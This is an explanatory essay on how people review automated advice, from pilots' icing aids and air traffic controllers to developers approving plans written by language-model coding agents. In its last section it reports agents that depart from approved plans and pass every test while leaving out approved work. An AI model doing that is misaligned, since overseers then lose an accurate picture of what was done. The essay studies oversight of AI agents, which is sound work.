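Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and a wrong repair wastes 90 seconds. If the aid is wrong once in 19 faults, each 10-second check saves less than five seconds on average, so a person who cares only about time would skip it. Checking would save time overall only if a wrong repair wasted more than 190 seconds. On these invented but plausible figures, students who obeyed the instruction to check lost time. Checking saves even less if it sometimes fails to reveal an error, as it did for the 16 students who had opened everything.

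When a wrong decision could kill people, L is large enough to justify almost any check, though reviewers may not act on a harm they rarely see. Designers can reduce C by placing the two or three readings that could refute a diagnosis next to it. Reviewers who open the data but don't take it in may also need the display to mark any reading that conflicts with the diagnosis.

### Ice on the wings or on the tail

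Pilots who encounter ice while approaching an airport have little time to check, and a wrong decision can make the aircraft stall. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), and the recoveries are roughly opposite, so the correct action depends on the correct diagnosis. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but pulls back for a tailplane stall.

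In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two ways of advising pilots about ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Nine had a command display, which recommended a response, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. There was ice on the wings in eight approaches and on the tailplane in eight, and there was none in four. The aid was right 70% of the time.

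Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in a progress paper from the same icing project, give the share of cases in which the aircraft stalled.

| | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate advice | 18% |
| Inaccurate advice | 89% |

Accurate advice prevented some stalls, but inaccurate advice nearly tripled them. Weighted by the aid's 70% reliability, the two stall rates for aided pilots average about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. On these figures, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. This is a rough estimate, because Bragg and colleagues don't state how many approaches each percentage covers, and pilots might follow a more reliable aid more readily, which would make each error more likely to cause a stall.

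The shaking of the aircraft contradicted the inaccurate advice. Discussing the experiment, Manzey and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to pilots following the advice despite what they could feel. The shaking may have been hard to interpret, though. When Bragg and colleagues surveyed 386 regional airline pilots, 93% said that they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots can't always see the tailplane from the cockpit, and most were probably much less practised at judging ice by feel. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate advice did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar, which fits this explanation.

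Inaccurate advice also did more harm as a command than as a status display. One possible reason is that the pilot can test a status display directly. If it shows ice on the wings, the pilot can check whether the shaking feels like wing ice. A pilot who sees a command to lower the nose must first work out which diagnosis it is based on, and may not do this when the aircraft is close to a stall.

The life-support experiment found no such difference. Between 36% and 50% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, whether the aid stopped at the diagnosis, listed the repair actions or also carried them out. Each version had only 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The results may also have been similar because all three versions stated a diagnosis, which gave every student a claim to test against the readings. It seems to matter whether the reviewer can see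 the assumption behind a recommendation, not only how much of the work the machine does. The short reasons in the US Army convoy experiment may have helped in the same way.

Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, accepted that a command may be better when a pilot has to react immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They preferred a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. Their advice doesn't settle which display to use for an imminent stall, where the pilot has to react immediately and the wrong recovery can be disastrous.

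### Telling pilots how confident the aid is

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell which advice to reject. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 15 instructor pilots a continually updated display of the icing aid's confidence, while another 15 knew only its overall reliability. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

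The pilots who were shown updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is a different skill from rejecting bad advice at the start, and in this task it could save the aircraft. Pilots may think of the alternative more easily if the display has already given them reason to doubt the diagnosis.

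The pilots may have stalled less often without checking the advice more carefully. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that many of them reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. They could do this without paying attention to the aircraft's shaking, but it meant they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

Whether the rule works depends on how often low-confidence advice is right. Suppose the plane certainly has ice on either the wings or the tail, so a pilot who rejects one diagnosis can adopt the other.

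| Low-confidence advice is right | Correct if the pilot always accepts it | Correct if the pilot always rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 25% | 75% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 40% |

If low-confidence advice is right only a quarter of the time, a pilot who rejects all of it will do much better than one who accepts all of it, and can avoid many stalls without examining any evidence. In the Australian vehicle task, the less confident advice was right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it does harm. This could be one reason confidence information improved results in the icing simulator but not in the vehicle task, although the two tasks also differed in time pressure, consequences and participants.

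Even at 25%, the rule discards every piece of low-confidence advice that is right. A pilot who responded to low confidence by examining the evidence could do better, if the evidence was clear and there was time. For a pilot seconds from a stall, the rule may be the best option available. In slower work, an organisation that sees errors fall after adding a confidence display should find out whether its reviewers are checking more or just applying a rule, because the rule will fail if the aid's confidence becomes misleading.

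### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People sometimes reject advice for reasons unrelated to any error in it. In the MUFASA project, which studied why air traffic controllers accept or refuse automation, controllers reviewed what appeared to be a machine's solutions to traffic problems. Unknown to them, some were replays of their own earlier solutions. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that they rejected 61 of these 256 replays, or 23.8%.

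If a controller's own solution counts as sound, all 61 rejections were disuse. TU Delft suggests that controllers may be inconsistent, solving the same problem differently on different days, or that they may dislike advice from any source, including colleagues, not just machines.

Inconsistency is not necessarily a failing. A controller can usually separate two aircraft on crossing paths by turning either one, and may have no strong reason to choose the same one each time. A controller who has a different workable solution in mind may reject the proposed one without believing it is unsafe. Controllers may also have been right to reject some of their original solutions the second time, because those solutions were poor. The label "sound" is as uncertain here as it was for the pilots who preferred to pass upwind of a storm.

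These rejections matter for any experiment that counts rejected plans as detected errors. Suppose that reviewers reject 40% of faulty plans, and that they would have rejected 24% of plans anyway, for reasons of taste, inconsistency or dislike of advice. If k is the share of faulty plans in which they actually notice the fault, then

k + (1 − k) × 0.24 = 0.40

which makes k about 0.21. The reviewers would have noticed the fault in only about half of the faulty plans they rejected. The calculation is crude, because it assumes that noticing a fault is all-or-nothing and unrelated to the other reasons for refusing. It does show that a correct rejection rate can greatly overstate how many faults reviewers notice.

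A more direct test is to ask reviewers what was wrong with the plan. In the second life-support experiment, 73 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall all the readings they had checked, which is good evidence that most of them had found the contradiction. Researchers could similarly ask a controller who rejects a replay which aircraft would come too close. If none would, the controller was expressing a preference rather than catching an error.

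TU Delft planned a follow-up to separate the explanations. Researchers can test for inconsistency by having controllers solve the same problem more than once without advice. They can test for a dislike of machines by presenting the same solution as a colleague's or as a computer's and comparing how often controllers refuse it. The follow-up was also to examine whether transparency affects acceptance. If controllers reject replays mainly because they would solve the problem differently that day, an explanation might persuade them to accept more replays, but that increase would not measure their ability to catch a faulty solution.

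## People reviewing plans written by language models

Many people now review machine-written plans in ordinary computer work. An *agent*, here a language model connected to tools such as a calendar, a bank account or a code repository, lists its proposed steps and waits for approval. This is management by consent, as in the cockpit. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how it works in programming. In "plan mode", coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex first read the relevant files without changing them, then write a plan for which files to modify and how. The developer can ask for revisions, and the agent starts work only when the developer accepts the plan.

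Plans written by a language model are usually fluent and well organised whether or not they will work, so the writing gives the reviewer few clues to errors. With a route planner, the reviewer can compare the proposed route with the weather on the same map. A language model's plan may also leave out a step, with nothing in the text to mark the gap. The officers who adopted Weasel's incomplete list of enemy positions had the same problem. Many tasks also have no single right plan. Two competent people would summarise the same meeting differently, which makes it hard for a reviewer to say that a plan is wrong and for a researcher to decide which plans to count as faulty.

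A written plan also constrains an agent less than a programmed route constrains an autopilot. The autopilot follows fixed rules, while the agent interprets each sentence of the plan again when it acts on it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often departed from their plans and that a poor plan gave worse results than no plan.

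Engineers using the coding system HULA approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. Like the dispatchers' acceptance rate for Flyways, this rate does not separate good plans from bad ones.

### Six errands, three with flawed plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people supervise an agent on six everyday errands. The agent's plans were sound for three errands and flawed for the other three:

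- For two currency exchanges, the plan put both transactions under one main step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so the second exchange never happened.
- For a credit card repayment, the plan left out looking up the full card number, of which the user had given only the last five digits.
- For a television repair, the plan ended with an extra step that matched none of the agent's tools.

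About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and the others had to use it as it was. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected each of the agent's actions, while the agent worked alone for the rest. All participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and answered yes or no. The errands were simulated, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models.

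The table combines the groups with and without step-by-step approval, so its percentages are approximate. The "trusted" column covers only the 127 people who could not edit the plans, because the others might have changed the plans they were judging.

| Errand | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome, no editing | Correct outcome, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 12% |
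| Card repayment | Flawed | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% | 44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Return flights | Sound | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 15% | 12% |

If a "yes" counts as accepting the plan, these people accepted about 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones, so their correct rejection rate was 13%. Their d′ was about zero, meaning their answers did not distinguish sound plans from flawed ones. Their c was about −1.1, meaning they leaned strongly towards trusting the agent.

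This result is worse than it looks, because all three flawed plans were for errands that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. People who perceived more risk tended to trust the plan less, so even people who noticed nothing wrong should have rejected the flawed plans more often.

### Whether trusting a flawed plan was a mistake

He and colleagues asked people whether the plan could produce a correct outcome, but scored the answers against their own rating of the plan's quality, which didn't always match the outcome. The card repayment came out right about three times in four even though its plan was missing a step, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. He and colleagues write in the appendix that the missing step prevents correct execution, which does not fit their results. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary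 that did not match the request, so someone who distrusted the plan would usually have been right about the outcome but scored as wrong.

The currency errand is the clearest test because the unedited plan never worked, yet 84% of people trusted that plan. The two sound plans, for the alarms and the flights, usually worked, and people trusted them 91% of the time. On this fairer comparison, d′ is about 0.3, so people still had very little ability to tell good plans from bad.

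The people in these groups also had little reason to check the plan closely. They could not change it, and the £0.05 bonus rewarded good plans and correct results, not accurate judgments about trust. An employee accountable for a payment would probably read more carefully.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being plausible, since all of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. A tidy display of calculations might give the same false reassurance. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". But every plan was well presented, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more flaws in rougher-looking plans.

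The currency plan's flaw was also hard to see because the plan mentioned both transactions, with the right amounts and currencies. Comparing it with the request line by line would not have revealed the flaw, which appeared only when the agent converted the text into actions. This was an implementation conflict, like the runway change that deletes a descent's altitude restrictions. The participants' tutorial had explained the rule of one action per main step, but they had to remember it and think to apply it.

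### What people did when they could edit

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. The plan for the currency errand needed one step split into two, but only about 12% of the people who could edit it ended up with both transactions done.

Editing also damaged sound plans. On He and colleagues' five-point scale, all three sound plans started at 5, and the average quality of each fell when people could edit it. The alarm plan fell furthest, to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the share of correct outcomes dropped from 92% to 79%. The average for the television repair plan also fell, although it only needed its last step deleted. People deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, so some of the damage may have come from removing details the agent needed.

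These figures slightly understate the harm, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

Letting reviewers edit the plans raised the share of correct outcomes by an average of about 2 or 3 percentage points for the three flawed plans and lowered it by an average of about 6 for the three sound ones. At those rates, editing would improve outcomes overall only if more than roughly 70% of plans were flawed. This estimate is rough, and the overall difference in outcomes was not statistically significant. But a working agent's plans would presumably be flawed much less often than that, so reviewers who can't tell which plans need changing would mostly edit sound ones.

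Reviewers kept a sound plan but introduced a fault into it, and the agent then carried out the faulty version with their approval. The usual scoring scheme leaves out this kind of error because it is neither misuse nor disuse.

### Approving each action

Reviewing one action at a time helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent went wrong later. The agent tended to select the first itinerary it found, when only the second met the request. When it worked alone, 3–6% of the trips came out right, compared with 22–23% when people had to approve each action. This significant improvement makes sense because a particular itinerary is easier to compare with the request than a plan step to select one. But more than three-quarters of the people who had to approve the agent's choice still ended up with the wrong trip.

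He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in the planning. People who could do both got the most correct outcomes (56%), and those who could only edit the plan got the fewest (47%), though these differences could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of involvement increased parts of the workload and made people less confident. The lower confidence may have been an improvement, given how much people trusted plans that were wrong.

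In 717 cases the agent started with a high-quality plan, and it still got 235 of them wrong, about a third. In nearly all of these failures, the agent got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents make far fewer such mistakes, but a reviewer who approves a good plan still has not checked that the agent followed it.

### Prompts that make the reviewer think

One remedy for accepting plausible plans too quickly is a *cognitive forcing prompt*, which makes people think about the machine's output before they can accept it. A demanding version has reviewers make their own plan before seeing the proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead develop general rules about when to follow the machine. This would explain why adding an explanation often fails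 to help, since people following a rule don't need to read it. Their prompts reduced overreliance on single recommendations, but people found the task more difficult and frustrating.

Researchers later tested prompts of this kind on whole plans in an online experiment with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed five plans for writing tasks, and three of the plans contained one kind of planted fault.

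| Task | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | Wrong step: emphasise the positive comments, although many reviews were negative |
| Persuasive essay on importing medicines | None |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | Missing step: list the follow-up actions, which the task had asked for |
| News summary for the Anne Frank House | Irrelevant steps, such as emphasising the symbolic importance of the diary |

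GPT-4o had written each plan in advance, along with a finished draft that followed the plan and so contained the same planted fault. Participants saw the plan and the draft together. They rated how ready the work was, answered any prompt, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers then read the feedback to see whether the participant had identified the fault.

There were four groups:

- The 60 people with *no prompt* clicked a button to proceed.
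- The 45 people with the *assumptions prompt* picked at least one step of the plan and said what the model had assumed there, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- The 50 people with the *what-if prompt* picked the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The other 59 people answered *both* prompts, one after the other.

All participants knew that good feedback could earn a bonus, so even the group with no prompt had more incentive to look for faults than most people reviewing a model's plan.

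### Whether the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance

Overreliance, or misuse, meant accepting one of the three faulty pieces of work. It was least common with the assumptions prompt and most common with the what-if prompt. The difference between these two was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), and the effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. No other pair of groups differed significantly.

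The researchers conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance. But the difference between that prompt and no prompt was not significant, so the study does not show that it reduced overreliance. The assumptions prompt might have helped a little while the what-if prompt did some harm, perhaps by drawing attention to a correct step. Overall accuracy, which also counts the sound plans, fits this possibility. The assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by the group with both prompts, the group with no prompt and the what-if group.

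The experiment could have missed a real benefit because the groups were small and each person reviewed only three faulty plans. However, the statistical tests treated each person's judgments on different tasks as independent. People who miss one fault are probably more likely to miss another, so the evidence for these results is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person and for differences in background and thinking style. Its results, reported in an appendix, suggest the opposite.

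| | Rank by accuracy in the main results | Adjusted accuracy in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt | 1 | 33% |
| Both prompts | 2 | 42% |
| No prompt | 3 | 52% |
| What-if prompt | 4 | 58% |

According to the appendix, the odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75, p = 0.002). Taken literally, this means the recommended prompt made people considerably worse at reviewing plans.

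The statistical model in the appendix most likely had its outcome coded backwards, so that it predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones. The order of the groups is exactly reversed from the main results, which adjusting for people's backgrounds would be unlikely to do by itself. People were also less accurate on the three faulty plans in the main results but more accurate on them in the appendix. The appendix reports that people who scored higher on open-minded thinking were less accurate, which would be odd. One sentence there describes the low figure for the assumptions prompt as a lower chance of being wrong.

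If the coding was reversed, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% with no prompt, and the appendix would support the headline claim more strongly than the main results do. But the appendix contains another contradiction, because a separate comparison of the same two groups gives p = 0.33. Correcting for the number of comparisons wouldn't explain the difference, since it would raise a p-value of 0.002 only to about 0.01. Settling this would require rerunning the analysis on the original data. Until then, the experiment supports preferring the assumptions prompt to the what-if prompt, but it doesn't establish that either is better than no prompt.

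### Prompts that contained hints

The assumptions prompt's advantage over the what-if prompt may also have come from hints rather than from a better kind of thinking. It offered answers written for each step, and some of them pointed to the planted fault. The plan for the council summary had no step for follow-up actions, and anyone who opened the prompt for its last step saw "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness" as one possible assumption. For the report on the app, the options for the faulty step contrasted highlighting the positives with presenting a balanced view. The what-if prompt used the same general wording for every task and gave no such hints.

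Researchers could test whether reviewers benefited from thinking about assumptions or from the suggested answers by giving one group the assumptions question alone. If that group caught as many faults as the group that also saw suggested answers, thinking about assumptions would explain the improvement. If it caught no more than the group with no prompt, the suggested answers would explain it.

Hints could still be useful in practice, as short reasons were in the US Army's convoy experiment. But in the experiment with hints, GPT-4o wrote most of the options for plans whose faults the researchers had requested. A working agent would have to list the assumptions behind its own plan, and would probably omit any it had not identified. A reviewer who checked every item on the list might reasonably think that nothing else needed checking.

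The experiment also shows how hard it is to score plans that have no single right answer. A museum director might reasonably want a sentence about the importance of Anne Frank's diary, but a participant who agreed would have missed the planted fault. The draft summary of the council meeting describes the vote as unanimous, while the minutes record only that the motion carried. A reviewer who objected to this but did not mention follow-up actions would have found a real error and missed the planted one. Some of what the researchers counted as overreliance may therefore have been disagreement about the task or attention to a different error.

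Participants' opinions again did not match the measured effects. They rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not reliably reduce overreliance compared with any other group.

In a second study, 12 people thought aloud while reviewing the same kind of work. Before any prompt appeared, four read the plan first, five went mainly to the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. The prompts led people back to steps they had skipped and to the source material. The study also shows that a plan competes with the finished work for attention, and that some reviewers will treat the plan as background when they have both.

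### Programmers who check the plan or the code

Programmers usually see the plan before the code exists, so they have to decide how much to check at each stage. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people about this, nine who worked at software companies and one student. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or simply approved them. One spent "less than five minutes" on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Another read at most a page before accepting a plan.

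Five participants had accepted plans that they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to check the code later. This can be a sensible use of time, because code is more exact than a plan and a programmer can test it. But checking late can also take more time. One of the five estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

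By contrast, another interviewee, a programmer, left most of the coding to agents and hardly reviewed the finished code "because I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". The programmer used the plan to choose a few core parts to inspect.

Carefully reviewing either the plan or the code provides one check, as long as the reviewer actually does it. Faults can get through when the reviewer becomes less consistent or when two people share the work. The person approving the plan may assume that someone will read the code, while the person approving the code assumes that someone has read the plan. Relying on plan review also requires the agent to follow the plan. One interviewee had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out of the code.

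One programmer said that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Approving every action had helped with the trip to Japan, but that experiment involved six errands in a single session, and people who approve actions all day may stop reading them.

Some faults would have escaped a careful reader too. One interviewee described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems that a network restriction made impossible. The restriction was recorded deep in another team's documentation. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Because reading the plan more slowly won't reveal such faults, reviewers need to know what the agent looked at so that they can consider what it left out.

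The interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. Felder and colleagues found the ten people through their own professional contacts, and the accounts rely on memory. Someone who remembers losing 30 minutes because they skipped a section may have skipped many others without a problem.

### A plan that lists what it takes for granted

Felder and colleagues used the interviews to design Waypoint, a code editor extension that replaces the plain text of a plan with a structured document. The plan must list the files and documents the agent examined and those it could not reach. Each important assumption is labeled as based on something in the code, a named outside source, a test the agent will run later, or nothing at all. The plan also includes the agent's main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and each phase ends with conditions the work must meet. Details that only the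 agent needs are collapsed. The reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a condition, then send the plan back for revision.

Unlike the assumptions prompt, Waypoint does not require reviewers to respond to each assumption. Its designers worried that compulsory confirmations would lead to the habit they were trying to prevent, so an assumption stands unless the reviewer rejects it. The list therefore works as a kind of management by exception, though the plan itself still needs consent.

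Sixteen people with professional programming experience each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The plans were for new features in a bookmark manager that none of them had seen before. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and about 8 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions.

| What reviewers asked for | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
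|---|---|---|
| Tests, conditions or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Changes to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Changes to how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| All requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |

The extra time was therefore associated with more attention to substance. But in seven of the 32 sessions, participants made no requests or comments, even though they knew researchers were studying how they reviewed plans.

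The developers felt more in control with Waypoint and better able to judge the plan's assumptions. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.9 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale). But their scores on a short quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly. With 16 people and three questions per plan, the quiz could have missed an improvement, but the format may also have increased people's confidence more than their understanding.

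The experiment had no planted faults, so it does not show whether the developers would have rejected a bad plan more often. The agents were much better than the one in the errands experiment. All 32 plans led to code that passed every test of the requested features, and so did 16 attempts without a plan. With agents this capable, serious faults will rarely occur by chance in an experiment of this size. Researchers would have to plant one, for example by giving the agent outdated documentation, and then compare how many reviewers noticed the false assumption in each format.

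The agents sometimes passed the tests without doing everything the developers had approved. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests in the accepted plans and found that the agents had followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. The requests differed between the two formats, so the rates are not directly comparable. In one session with an ordinary plan, the agent finished the server side of a feature but left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions, and the code still passed every feature test. Only comparing the finished code with the approved plan would have revealed the omission.
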